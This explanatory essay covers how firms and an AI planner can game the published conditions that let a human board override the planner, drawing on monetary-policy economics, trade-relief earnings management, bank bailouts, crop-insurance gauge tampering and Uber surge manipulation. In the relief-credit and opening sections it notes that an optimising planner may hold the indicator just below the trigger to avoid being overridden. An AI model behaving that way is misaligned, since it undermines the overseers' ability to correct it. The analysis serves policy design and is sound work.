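# How private agents and an AI planner can game the conditions that trigger an override

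## An AI planner, its override and the two reasons for overriding

An AI planner is an automated system that sets policy, such as prices, credit terms, disaster relief or interest rates, for people and firms who respond to what they expect it to do next. An override replaces the planner's action with another, either through a human decision or through an automatic rule that humans wrote beforehand. A planner may work from a bad model or bad data, so whoever installs one will normally want a way to overrule it. A trigger can limit that power. It is a rule that maps a measured quantity, called the indicator, to an override, often by setting a threshold at which the override takes effect.

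Once the condition for an override is public, firms that would gain from an override can try to bring the condition about, and a planner that optimises some objective may settle on behaviour that keeps the measured value just short of the trigger. No single field studies this combination. Economists have studied its parts for half a century, mostly with governments and central banks in mind, and they began by asking why a well-meaning planner would need to bind itself.

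### Why a planner's promises matter

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build there, but once houses exist, it would rather pay for dams and levees than let them flood. People would live elsewhere if they were sure the government wouldn't protect them. Because they expect protection, they build there, and the army engineers then put up the levees.

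An invented example shows how sensible choices at every step add up to a bad result. Suppose that ten households would each gain 4 by living on the plain instead of the hill, that flooding costs each unprotected house on the plain 15, and that a levee costs the government 100. Households that expect no levee stay on the hill. If all ten build on the plain, a levee would prevent 150 in flood damage, so a government that cares about its citizens builds it. The households gain 40 in total but the levee costs 100, so the region is 60 worse off than if everyone had believed the government would refuse. A single household could not have forced this, because protecting one house saves only 15. The government builds the levee only if there are at least seven houses on the plain, since protecting seven saves 105, so each household that builds there relies on others to do the same.

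Economists call the problem time inconsistency: the plan that was best when the government announced it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott set it out for two periods. In slightly changed notation, let p₁ and p₂ be the policies in the two periods, a₁ and a₂ what people do, and W the welfare that results. People look ahead, so a₁ depends on p₂ as well as on p₁. A government that reaches the second period takes a₁ as settled and picks p₂ so that

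∂W/∂p₂ + (∂W/∂a₂)(∂a₂/∂p₂) = 0.

A government that could fix p₂ from the start would add a further term to the left-hand side:

(∂a₁/∂p₂) × [∂W/∂a₁ + (∂W/∂a₂)(∂a₂/∂a₁)].

The first factor is the number of extra houses that the prospect of a levee brings onto the plain. The bracket is what each extra house does to welfare. Unless one of the two is zero, the choices differ, and the government that decides afresh each time does worse. (Somewhat confusingly, Kydland and Prescott call this government's policy the "consistent" one, because at every date it is the best choice from there on.)

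Better forecasting does not close the gap. Kydland and Prescott assume that everyone agrees on the objective and that the policymaker knows the size and timing of its policies' effects and considers the entire future. The loss still arises because people act on what they expect later policymakers to do, and nothing makes those policymakers take that earlier effect into account. People need only some knowledge of how policy responds to circumstances, not an exact prediction, and firms that can watch an AI planner for a few years will surely have that knowledge.

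Commitment does help, meaning a policy that is announced in advance and kept even when breaking it would look better at the time. Software seems well suited to this, because a planner programmed to refuse levees will keep refusing them however many houses are built. But the people who hold the override still have the discretion that Kydland and Prescott worried about, so how credible the planner's promise is depends on when the public expects those people to step in.

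### Two kinds of override

An override is error-correcting if it replaces the planner's action because the planner's model, data or execution is wrong, and reoptimising if it does so because a promise that was best when it was made is no longer convenient to keep.

On the flood plain, the two reasons for overriding the planner can look identical to someone outside the human board, who sees only a promise of no levees and then a levee. In one case, the planner's map wrongly classed a low-lying district as dry ground, families built there in good faith, and the board orders a levee to protect them. In the other, the map was right and the families knew they were building on the plain, but the board orders a levee because the houses are now there. The first levee need not encourage anyone to build on ground that the map marks as wet, whereas the second rewards people for doing so.

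Suppose, again with invented figures, that firms begin 90% sure that the board only corrects errors. Such a board overrides in one year out of ten, while a board that also reoptimises does so in four years out of ten. If firms see overrides but not the reasons for them, one override lowers their confidence to 69%. A second in the following year lowers it to 36%, and a third to 12%. A year without an override raises their confidence, but it takes four such years to undo the effect of one override. The board may have only corrected errors throughout, with a planner that happened to make more of them than usual. Firms will still start to keep thinner reserves or build on lower ground, because rescue now looks likely.

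A board that has just reoptimised has every reason to claim, as an honest board would, that it was correcting a forecast that turned out wrong. After the event, almost any broken promise can pass for such a correction. Giving up the override would restore belief in the promise but leave real errors in place.

### The remedy and its ancestor

The proposed solution is to allow an override only when an observable sign of error appears. In the calculation above, firms lost faith because the two kinds of board overrode at different rates. If both kinds must wait for the same public sign, and both act when it appears, firms can no longer infer from an override which board they face. The planner then promises to keep to its rule unless the sign appears, and people can still base their plans on that conditional promise.

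Monetary policy is where economists first worked out this compromise. Kydland and Prescott's second main example has the same structure as the flood plain. Unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation turns out higher than people expected:

unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation), with λ positive.

A central bank that chooses the best inflation rate each period is tempted to create surprise inflation to reduce unemployment. The public knows this and expects higher inflation. The country ends up with too much inflation and no less unemployment, so a bank that had to hold prices stable would do better. But a rigid rule also does harm when something happens that its designers didn't foresee.

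Flood and Isard (1989), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, considered a central bank that does not know the exact structure of the economy or the probabilities of the shocks that may hit it. In principle, the bank could learn from each new kind of shock and extend its rule accordingly, but waiting for that formal learning to finish is harmful when the shocks are rare. When time inconsistency is also a serious problem, Flood and Isard found it attractive to combine a simple rule that outsiders can verify with room for discretion. This mixed strategy needs an escape clause, which suspends the rule under stated exceptional conditions. Later work refined the idea and found problems with it. Susanne Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, modelled a central banker whom the government can overrule at some loss to itself, and Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate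 Escape Clauses*, argued that an escape clause can help to cause the crisis it is meant to relieve.

The argument for an escape clause applies to AI planners with little change, and may be stronger for them, because a system that learns from data has the least data on rare events. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) makes this point about banking crises, which occur in a typical OECD country in about one year out of 43.

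The sign itself may not carry over so well. *Rules vs. Discretion* (2003), an explainer from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, distinguishes a flat rule ("no flood relief, period") from one that prescribes different responses to different circumstances. Suppose a rule of the second kind promises relief whenever the river rises above a certain mark. Householders can't affect the river's height, but if the rule instead promises relief whenever enough houses flood, they can do a lot to trigger it, starting with where they build. Most measures of economic distress are more like the number of flooded houses than the height of the river, because people's own choices affect them.

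### Two reasons for doubt

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, missed loan payments may have closely tracked a planner's forecasting errors in the years when no decision depended on them. Once enough missed payments trigger relief, some firms have a reason to miss a payment deliberately.

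The Lucas critique, from Robert Lucas's 1976 paper, concerns the model rather than the indicator. People adapt their behaviour to the policy they face, so a model that fits their behaviour under the old policy may fail under a new one. A planner that learned from years without a trigger may therefore mispredict how firms will act once there is one.

Anti-money-laundering checks are an everyday example of the first problem. Banks run systems that raise an alert when a transaction exceeds a set size or fits a set pattern. *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (Bank for International Settlements, 2025) describes how launderers break large sums into many small transfers to stay below the threshold. It also reports that it is not uncommon for 95% or more of the alerts to concern innocent customers. If crossing the threshold brought relief, people would try to cross it instead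 of staying below it, and the rule would be just as easy to game.

Retraining the planner on fresh data does not by itself solve the second problem. Kydland and Prescott examined the equivalent for human policymakers, who estimate a model, choose a policy, watch behaviour change and estimate again. In most of their examples the cycle settled on the inferior "consistent" policy, because the policymaker never allowed for the effect of its own rule on how people decide. In some plausible cases the cycle never settled, and the attempts to stabilise the economy made it less stable. An AI planner could run through this cycle faster than any ministry, but speed alone would not make it allow for the effect of its rule on people's decisions.

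### Where automated planning stands

Proposals for an AI planner are most concrete in central banking, though even there AI mostly advises. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) lists four main uses: compiling statistics, analysing the economy to support monetary policy, overseeing payment systems, and supervising banks and financial stability. It expects most central banks to deploy "copilots" that assist staff in the near term, and advises them to prepare for "agents" that could take over narrowly defined tasks in the medium term. In *Artificial intelligence and human capital* (2025), Bell, Gadanecz and colleagues expect the shift to agents within the next decade and regard human oversight as essential to it. But in a survey by the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum, a think tank, more than 60% of central-bank respondents said AI tools did not yet support their core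 operations, according to finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks*.

The European Central Bank (ECB) already uses something close to an anomaly signal. Since the end of 2022 it has prepared monetary policy with the help of a machine-learning model that uses 60 economic variables to produce a central inflation forecast and a range of likely rates. Arce, Klieber and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence*, explain that staff assess risk by how far this range lies from the official projection. In the second and fourth quarters of 2025 the range lay mostly or entirely above the projection, and inflation came in 0.2 percentage points higher than projected. This is encouraging, but it covers only a handful of quarters. The setting is also less demanding than a relief programme, because the signal informs a discussion among economists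 and doesn't automatically trigger an intervention.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises work by Hinterlang and Taenzer (2024), who used a learning algorithm as the central bank in a model of the US economy fitted to data from 1987 to 2007. The algorithm's best simple rule cut the bank's loss, a measure of how far the economy strays from target, by more than 35% compared with both standard interest-rate formulas and the Federal Reserve's actual decisions. *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (Wang, 2025) compares nine such methods on another model fitted to US data. One of the simplest did best, though the spread of its scores was about half their average.

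Both exercises are open to the Lucas critique, because the simulated economy responds to interest rates as the real one did under human central bankers, and nobody in it notices that the rule-setter has changed. Hinterlang and Taenzer partly answer this objection by also testing their rules in eleven DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) models, which typically include households and firms that look ahead. In those models, inflation and output varied less under their rules than under the standard formulas.

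In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) have a small language model set policy in a simulated economy. Given the state of the economy and the latest shift in economic commentary, the language model picks a monetary or fiscal action within set bounds and is scored on what happens next. The action enters the simulator as a shock that fades over time, so the simulated households have little room to learn how the language model tends to act and plan around it. Dubey and colleagues caution that training on several simulators cannot remove the errors the simulators share with their makers' assumptions.

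Formal authority may matter less than it seems. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that limiting AI to advice will not last, because officials who come to trust and depend on a system may have no practical alternative to accepting its recommendations. Danielsson (2024) calls such a system a "shadow decision-maker" in *When AI becomes a central banker and supervisor*. The private-sector dangers he lists include well-funded firms deliberately creating market stress or manipulating the authorities' AI directly.

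### The relief-credit example

In an invented example, an AI planner runs a relief-credit rule for a region. After a bad season, it lends to firms on terms set by a published formula. The terms are deliberately modest so that firms keep their own reserves. An anomaly index from 0 to 20 measures how far observed distress (late loan payments, lay-offs and closures) exceeds the planner's forecast. When the index reaches 16, a human board suspends the rule and grants emergency relief on better terms, because it takes such a large gap to mean that the planner has misjudged the region.

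Let s be the true state, the reading the index would show if nobody tried to influence it. Let m be the amount of manipulation. The board sees only the sum,

x = s + m,

and the trigger fires when x is 16 or more. A manufactured trigger is a firing that would not have happened had nobody acted to bring it about, so it requires s below 16 and x at or above it.

| True state s | Manipulation m | Reading x | What happens |
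|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0 | 13 | The rule stays in force |
| 17 | 0 | 17 | The trigger fires on real distress |
| 13 | 3 | 16 | The trigger fires, and firms manufactured it |
| 17 | 2 | 19 | The trigger fires, as it would have done anyway |

Manipulation includes false reports, such as a firm exaggerating its losses, and real acts, such as a firm withholding an affordable loan payment to push the index up. The prospect of relief can also change behaviour without manipulation. A firm that keeps thin reserves because it expects a rescue, like the householder on the flood plain, raises s itself without aiming at any particular reading. The planner has the opposite incentive if its objective suffers when the board takes over, because it then scores better at a reading of 15 than at 16, whatever the true state of the region.

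## What private agents gain by setting off an override

Suppose a bad season has left the relief-credit index at 13, three points short of the 16 at which the board steps in. Every firm in the region would prefer the board's emergency terms to the planner's modest ones. Whether firms try to raise the index to 16 depends on how much the better terms are worth to them, how much it would cost to raise the index, and which firms would have to pay.

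### Three ways to raise the reading

A firm can falsify the reading by changing what it reports without changing its business. Firms that compete with imports have a motive to do this when they ask for protection, because the authorities use their profits to judge whether imports have injured them. Jones (1991), in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, found that managers used accruals to lower reported income while the US International Trade Commission investigated. (Accruals record income and costs before cash changes hands, so they involve some judgement by managers.) *Earnings management during antidumping investigations* found that Canadian firms that had complained of dumping, meaning imports sold at unfairly low prices, cut their reported earnings by 6.3% of lagged assets in the year of the investigation. Such estimates depend on a model of what the firms would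 otherwise have reported, and firms that ask for protection are often in real trouble, but the US and Canadian studies found similar behaviour.

A firm can also stage an event that is real but temporary. It might hold back a loan payment it could afford, or lay off workers it means to rehire. Ride-hailing drivers do the same when they log off together to push up the fare. Staging an event is harder to expose than falsifying a reading, such as by tampering with a rain gauge, because the event really happens. If a firm pays late, the bank's records will confirm it.

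A firm builds up exposure before anything has gone wrong, by running down its reserves or borrowing short-term. It earns more than a cautious firm would if the season is good. If the season is bad, its distress is real and lasting, and this raises the index without the firm doing anything more.

Falsifying and staging add only to the manipulation m, so the index falls back to the true state s once the firm corrects its books or makes its payment. Exposure raises s itself, so an audit that compares the index with the true state will find nothing wrong.

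Firms close to the threshold will probably prefer the cheap and quick methods. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who want to pass a test and can either improve, which takes more effort but is certain to work, or manipulate their score, which takes less effort but may fail. People just below the pass mark manipulate, while those further away improve if the effort is low enough. The parallel is loose, since exposure is also a gamble, but it suggests that falsified and staged distress will be most common at readings of 14 or 15.

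### The manipulation range

Treat the region's firms for now as a single agent that knows the true state s. Let T be the threshold, here 16. Relief is worth B to the agent, and moving the index by m costs cm²/2, so each further point costs more than the last. The agent gains nothing by stopping short of the threshold or by going past it. It therefore either does nothing or moves the index by exactly the gap, T − s, and moving it pays when

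c(T − s)²/2 ≤ B, that is, when T − s ≤ √(2B/c).

The right-hand side is the manipulation range, which is the farthest the true state can be from the threshold while private agents still gain by moving the indicator across it.

With B = 8 and c = 1, the range is √16 = 4. If the true state is 13, the agent spends 4.5 to gain 8. At 12 it spends 8 and breaks even, and at 11 it would have to spend 12.5, so it does not manipulate the index.

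Suppose that s is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 20. In 20% of seasons it is 16 or more, and real distress sets off the trigger. In another 20% it lies between 12 and 16, and the agent sets off the trigger deliberately. The board therefore overrides the planner in 40% of seasons instead of 20%, and half of its overrides are spurious.

Assuming an even spread usually understates the share of spurious overrides, because severe distress is usually rarer than moderate distress. If the likelihood of each state falls linearly from a peak at 0 to zero at 20, true states of 16 or more occur in 4% of seasons and states between 12 and 16 in 12%. Three in four overrides are then spurious, even though B and c are unchanged. So a designer needs to know how often the true state falls just below the threshold, as well as how wide the range is.

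The range shrinks slowly because of the square root. To halve it from 4 to 2, a designer would have to cut the value of relief from 8 to 2 or make manipulation four times as expensive. Doubt about whether the board will act has a similarly weak effect. If the board grants relief only half the time when the index reaches 16, a risk-neutral agent values relief at 4, and the range falls only to 2.8.

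Quadratic costs simplify the analysis, but the general pattern also holds without them. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) worked out who games an automated test under three cost functions. In each case, the people for whom gaming is worthwhile fall in a band just below the threshold.

Their analysis also applies to an index with several components. If costs rise in proportion to the change, people put all their effort into the component that moves the score at the lowest cost. If costs are quadratic, people spread their effort but still favour the components that cost less to move. Suppose that the relief-credit index is the plain average of a late-payment score and a lay-off score, and that raising the first by m costs m²/6 while raising the second by m costs m²/2. The least costly way to lift the index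 by 4 is to raise the late-payment score by 6, at a cost of 6, and the lay-off score by 2, at a cost of 2. The total cost is 8, which is equivalent to c = 1 in the main example. Late payments account for three quarters of the movement, so one easily moved component can make the whole index easy to move.

Real firms will misjudge the rule. In a user study, Ebrahimi and colleagues found that people tended to underestimate the most important feature of a scoring rule and overestimate the least important one. In their model, people who think the threshold is nearer than it is may spend money and still fall short, while others overshoot or give up when they could have succeeded. These errors blur the edges of the manipulation range, and they do not always help the designer. A firm that screens applicants can do worse when applicants misjudge the rule than when they understand it, because more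 qualified applicants may fall short while more unqualified ones overshoot.

### Free riders

A region contains more than one agent. Suppose that relief is worth 1 to each of eight firms, 8 in total, and that each firm can move the index only through its own payments and lay-offs, at a cost of 4m² for a movement of m. If each firm moves the index by half a point, each spends 1 and the index rises by 4, so the group has the same range as before. A firm acting alone will move the index by at most half a point, because relief is worth only 1 to it. If no firms cooperate and s is again evenly spread, manufactured triggers fall from 20% of seasons to 2.5%, and from half of all overrides to one in nine.

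Whether firms cooperate depends on what they expect of one another. Suppose the true state is 14, two points short of the trigger. A firm that expects the other seven to contribute a quarter of a point each can supply the last quarter point at a cost of 0.25 and gain 1, so it joins in. A firm that expects no help would have to spend 16, so it stays out. A firm that thinks the other seven would cover for it, at a cost of about 0.33 each, also has good reason to stay out, because relief reaches every firm in the region whether or not it contributed. This free-rider problem is the designer's main natural protection against staged distress.

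Leidy and Hoekman (1991), in *Spurious Injury as Indirect Rent Seeking*, analysed the same problem in trade policy, where governments protect industries that can show injury from imports. They pointed out that producers can feign injury, individually or collectively, because the usual indicators of an industry's health include things that producers control. Economists had mostly assumed that industries seek protection by lobbying. Feigned injury can complement lobbying, and it works to the extent that the industry overcomes the free-rider problem. Firms may distort their business merely because protection is on offer, so the harm can begin before the government grants any.

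A later article, *'Cleaning up' while cleaning up?* (Leidy and Hoekman, 1994), gives examples of how firms can try to win protection. They can use accounting practices, lay off enough workers to attract political attention, or bluff by announcing that they have cancelled a large expansion. They may also give up some current profit if they expect to recoup it under protection. To judge injury, the US authorities look at indicators including production, capacity use, market share, inventories, profits and employment, and commissioners have wide discretion over which to emphasise. These indicators matter because, according to a review of US unfair-trade cases cited in the article, nearly all rejected petitions failed the injury test.

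The law requires that imports caused the injury, but Leidy and Hoekman argue that trade regulators can seldom separate the causes, so injury from other sources also helps a petition. The relief-credit index has the same weakness, because firms can widen the gap between forecast and observed distress even when the planner has made no mistake.

Leidy and Hoekman explain how industries overcome free riding by drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, who observed that large economic groups with strong lobbies were all organised for some other purpose as well. In their own example, pollution control, a government that gives each producer an output quota also gives the industry a setting in which to act together. The government usually keeps newcomers out too, so new rivals cannot compete away the profits from protection. In a relief scheme, a trade association or a shared lender could play the same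 role.

Some evidence supports this account. Leidy and Hoekman cite a study of the US steel industry from 1982 to 1986, in which segments that had trouble forming a coalition obtained less favourable outcomes for a given degree of injury. *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe* tests the account more closely because it measures the manipulation itself. European firms that petitioned for antidumping duties managed their earnings less when there were more petitioners or when the petitioners were further apart, and more when accounting data directly affected the size of the tariff. Both results fit the arithmetic of the eight firms, although industries with many scattered producers also differ from concentrated ones in other ways.

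### Banks that fail together

Free riding protects a trigger only if each firm would lose more by raising the reading than it would gain from its own contribution. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) describes a case where this condition fails. In its model, a bank can either hold spare cash for a crisis or rely on short-term debt and invest on a larger scale. In a crisis, the bank's projects need fresh money, and a bank without spare cash must shrink unless the central bank lowers interest rates enough for it to borrow what it needs.

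Low interest rates reach every borrower, including those with worthless projects, so part of the damage they do is the same whether the central bank is saving one bank or all of them. The central bank accepts that damage only when enough banks are in trouble. In the same way, the government built the levee on the flood plain only for seven houses or more.

The example below puts invented figures into Farhi and Tirole's equations to show how this affects a bank's choices. It assumes that a crisis comes in one period out of five, that each unit invested yields 0.1 in safe cash, and that outside investors can claim 0.5 of its final return. For every 100 of its own capital, a bank can then invest 200 if it holds no spare cash, or 167 if it holds enough to survive a crisis without help. Bankers earn 1 on each unit they complete. The table gives their expected profit per 100 of capital.

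| Bank's choice | If the central bank rescues in a crisis | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| No spare cash | 200 | 160 |
| Enough cash to survive alone | 183 | 167 |

A bank that expects a rescue does better without spare cash, and a bank that expects none does better with it. (The cautious bank makes 183 instead of 167 when a rescue comes because it gets to keep the cash that it turned out not to need.)

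The central bank's decision depends in turn on how many banks lack spare cash. Suppose the banks have 100 of capital between them, and the central bank values each unit of investment it saves at 0.1 more than the subsidy costs savers. Low interest rates do a further 15 of damage, however many banks need them. If no bank has spare cash, a rescue saves 200 units of investment. That is worth 20, which exceeds the damage, so the central bank goes ahead. If only half the banks lack spare cash, a rescue is worth 10 and the central bank refuses, even before counting the subsidy that the low rate would give the other banks.

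Each bank therefore wants to do what the rest are doing, which economists call strategic complementarity. If banks expect the central bank to be tough, they hold cash and it never has to decide whether to rescue them. If they expect it to be soft, none of them holds cash and it has little option but to rescue them. Farhi and Tirole prove that both outcomes can be equilibria of the same economy. The equilibrium with rescues is better for bankers but has lower overall welfare.

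Once a rescue is likely, running without spare cash is the more profitable choice for each bank. No bank has to make a sacrifice for the others, as a firm does when it withholds a payment to raise the index, so there is no free-rider problem. The banks also don't have to talk to each other or falsify anything. An inspector who visited them in the crisis would find accurate books and real losses.

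Farhi and Tirole also let banks choose when their risks strike, and the banks choose to fail in the same circumstances as each other. Standard finance theory predicts the opposite, because capital costs less for a firm that does well when the market does badly. The banks' choice of circumstances is arbitrary in the model, so a designer can't tell beforehand which shock they will all be exposed to. When a crisis hits a larger share of banks, a rescue is easier to count on, so banks may hold less cash against a severe crisis than against a mild one.

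Breaking large banks into small ones achieves nothing in the basic model, because the rescue depends on the total amount of distress. A region with more firms is less able to stage distress together, but its firms can still drift into shared exposure. Farhi and Tirole's remedy is to require each bank to hold enough cash to survive without help, so that the only equilibrium is one without a rescue. They warn that in an earlier version of the model, banks could meet this requirement with toxic assets instead of safe ones. That makes falsification possible again, and it also becomes more profitable as more banks take part.

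Banks can also have a reason to take different risks from one another, because a bank that survives can take over one that fails. Farhi and Tirole discuss this effect, from work by Acharya and Yorulmazer, but exclude it by assuming that a project cannot continue without its original manager. In a farming region, a solvent firm could often buy a bankrupt neighbour's land cheaply, so firms there may have less incentive than banks to take the same risks.

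The evidence from banking is suggestive at best. In January 2007, ABN Amro's equity was about half as large as the short-term paper issued by the off-balance-sheet vehicles it administered. The bank may have expected a rescue, or it may have misjudged the risk. Farhi and Tirole allow for such misjudgement, and point out that when some banks take on too much exposure by mistake, a rescue becomes more likely, which gives other banks more reason to take on the same exposure deliberately.

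### Estimating the quantities

A designer should first list everyone who gains from an override, which may include more than the firms that receive relief. Lenders gain if relief helps those firms repay their loans, and workers gain if it keeps their employers in business. Leidy and Hoekman argue that even foreign exporters may welcome protection against their own goods if it takes the form of negotiated limits that let them charge more.

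The value of relief, B, is the difference between the board's terms and the planner's ordinary terms for as long as relief lasts, multiplied by the chance that the board grants it. A group of firms that borrows 400 at a rate two percentage points lower gains 8 in one year. If relief lasts three years, the group gains 24, and the manipulation range grows from 4 to 6.9.

The cost of manipulation is harder to observe, but a designer can estimate it by paying people to manipulate. If moving a measure by m points costs someone cm²/2 and earns them p per point, they will stop at m = p/c, where the next point costs as much as it pays. If a payment of 2 per point produces an average movement of 2 points, c is 1.

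Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built a smartphone app that recorded how 1,557 people in Kenya used their phones, and offered them randomly assigned rewards for changing particular habits. Outgoing calls and messages were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and text messages were easier than calls. Complex measures, such as how much the length of calls varied, were harder to manipulate than simple averages.

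Björkegren and colleagues then paid people if a decision rule classed them as, for example, high earners. Disclosing the rule reduced the accuracy of standard methods by 23% on average, but by only about 8% for a method that accounted for how hard each behavior was to manipulate. The experiment involved phone habits and small rewards, so it can't show what a firm would do to get an emergency loan. The method may still be useful for ranking the components of an index by how hard they are to manipulate.

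The cost of manipulation also differs between agents. According to Smith School of Business' *Telling a Tale for a Tariff*, private firms lowered their earnings more than public ones did in trade-relief cases, because public firms also have a share price to protect. Firms that were raising money from investors held back too. With B = 8, a firm whose c is 0.25 has a range of 8, while a firm whose c is 4 has a range of only 2. Where relief goes to individual firms and not to a whole region, such differences decide who receives it. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) concludes more generally that when two groups face the same threshold but different manipulation costs, the resulting errors perpetuate the advantage of the group with the lower costs. A relief scheme could therefore end up helping the firms with the best accountants instead of those in the most trouble.

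To judge whether firms can coordinate, a designer can count them and ask how far apart they are, whether they already belong to an association, and whether one firm gains so much that it would pay for the whole movement alone. These questions don't matter if exposure is already profitable for each firm by itself. The designer would then need to estimate how many firms must be in distress before the board will act, because a firm profits from joining the others only if it expects that many to run the same risk.

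## Recorded cases of manufactured triggers

People have manufactured triggers in crop insurance, ride-hailing and electricity markets. These cases all involved automatic payments or price rules, and none involved a human board overriding an AI planner. They are therefore evidence about what private agents will do, but not about how a planner would respond.

### Rain gauges in Colorado and Kansas

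Rainfall looks like an ideal indicator because farmers can't change the weather. One US crop-insurance policy for pasture and forage pays out based on rainfall alone. According to The Colorado Sun, government weather observers divide the land into squares 17 miles across, each with at least four reliable weather stations. A farmer picks two months that matter to the crop and a cut-off, such as 80% of the long-run average. If the stations record less rain than that in those months, the insurer pays, even if the grass grew well. Cover worth up to $2,000 costs about $200. The government pays about half of the premium, and the farmer doesn't pay the rest until the end of the season.

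Two ranchers near Springfield, Colorado, and others covered or damaged rain gauges between July 2016 and June 2017 so that the gauges recorded less rain than fell, according to *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado. The ranchers had insured the spring months, and by the end of June 2017 the group had collected about $3 million. In the notation of the relief-credit example, the true state s did not change and the ranchers supplied m.

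Weather staff had noticed storm clouds passing over stations that recorded no rain, and technicians filed more than a dozen repair reports. The head of the regional weather office at first suspected faulty instruments. She has never seen another case of tampering in her 31 years with the weather service. Investigators at the Department of Agriculture had also spotted warning signs in the insurance claims, and the two offices compared their findings in early 2017. A farmhand who had helped with the tampering later demanded money from one of the ranchers for his silence, then informed on the rancher anyway. The farmhand became the official whistleblower in a civil suit in December 2020.

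Prosecutors indicted both ranchers in 2023, and both pleaded guilty. They agreed to pay $3.1 million in restitution and $3.5 million to settle the civil claims, and went to prison, one for two months and the other for six. The guilty pleas make this the best-proven case of a manufactured trigger described here, though the civil claims remain allegations except where the ranchers admitted them in their pleas. The farmhand said the fraud dated back to at least 2010, and perhaps to 2001, but statutes of limitations hampered the government's pursuit of other years. He is also not an ideal witness to those years, because he had tried to sell his silence.

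The ranchers repaid about $6.6 million on a fraud that had brought in about $3 million. Even at that penalty, someone who ignored prison and legal fees would expect to profit from such a scheme unless the chance of detection exceeded 3/6.6, or about 45%. The payouts also arrived within months, while the guilty pleas took six years.

Other farmers in the same squares may have received payouts without knowing that anyone had tampered with the gauges. A payout was therefore not evidence of guilt, and federal agents had to take care not to implicate these farmers. Sharing the benefit with them did not deter the conspirators, whose own policies were large enough to make the tampering worthwhile.

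The Colorado Sun reports that tampering with gauges is rare and that prosecutors more often see farmers inflate their past harvests so that an ordinary harvest looks like a failure. In one North Carolina case, a couple who grew tomatoes did this and also faked a hailstorm by throwing buckets of ice cubes into their fields. Firms could similarly raise the relief-credit index, without showing any distress, by giving the planner overly optimistic figures before the season so that an ordinary season looks like a forecasting error.

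### Ride-hailing drivers who log off together

Uber's fare combines a base cost with a surge fee that rises when there are too few drivers for the number of customers. In 2019 a local television station reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport in Washington were switching off their apps together in the evening, waiting for the surge fee to rise, and then switching them back on. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) shows when drivers profit from doing this.

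Their simplest model has two drivers and an expected number of customers D, between one and two. With S drivers online, and S less than D, the fare is

fare = base + maximum surge × (D − S)/D.

If both drivers stay online, there is no surge, and each finds a customer with probability D/2. If one logs off, the driver who stays online is certain of a customer at a higher fare, and the one who logged off can return for the remaining demand, D − 1. If both log off, the fare reaches its maximum, and they return to share the customers before the pricing algorithm reacts.

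The table applies these rules to invented figures, with a base fare of $10 and D = 1.5. It shows each driver's expected earnings.

| Maximum surge | Both online | One logs off: online driver | One logs off: offline driver | Both log off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $7.50 | $11.00 | $5.50 | $9.75 |
| $12 | $7.50 | $14.00 | $7.00 | $16.50 |
| $18 | $7.50 | $16.00 | $8.00 | $21.00 |

With a maximum surge of $3, the drivers face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would earn more if both logged off, but each earns more by staying online whatever the other does, so neither logs off. At $12 the game is a stag hunt, in which each driver wants to do what the other does. Logging off earns $16.50 instead of $14 if the other driver also logs off, but $7 instead of $7.50 if he stays online, so each will log off only if he trusts the other to do the same. At $18 the game is trivial, because logging off earns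 more whatever the other driver does. With these figures, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at a maximum surge of $6, and becomes trivial at $15.

The free-rider problem protected the relief-credit trigger when eight firms had to act separately, but its effect therefore depends on the size of the reward, and a large enough surge removes it. More customers have the same effect, because a driver who logs off is then less likely to miss a fare.

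To find out whether drivers elsewhere behave like this, Schröder and colleagues recorded about 28 million price estimates for 137 Uber routes in 59 urban areas on six continents between 31 May and 25 June 2019. They could not see how many drivers were online, so they looked for a pattern in the prices. Base costs change slowly with traffic, while surge fees jump. At Reagan National, surges of about $10, each lasting about 20 minutes, recurred from 7 p.m. until 3 a.m.

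Schröder and colleagues concluded that changes in the number of available drivers must have played a large part in those surges. In the appendix to their preprint, they compared the surge fee with the number of seats on arriving aircraft to see whether arriving passengers might explain the surges. The correlation was at most 0.31 on the evening they examined most closely and reached about 0.39 on other evenings. Uber's premium service at the same airport hardly surged at all on the day they show.

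Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai had price patterns similar to those at Reagan National, where reporters had found drivers logging off on purpose. The evidence of manipulation in these cities is weaker because it rests on that similarity. Schröder and colleagues say their results do not directly imply that all the surges there were artificial. They also found no clear dividing line between places with suspicious surges and places without them, which is what one would expect if drivers manipulated the fare only some of the time.

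Uber responded to the reports from Reagan National by capping the surge fee. The cap evidently did not stop the surges, which still appear in the 2019 data, all peaking at the cap. Schröder and colleagues argue that a cap is not an effective response and may even encourage drivers to log off if customers are very sensitive to price.

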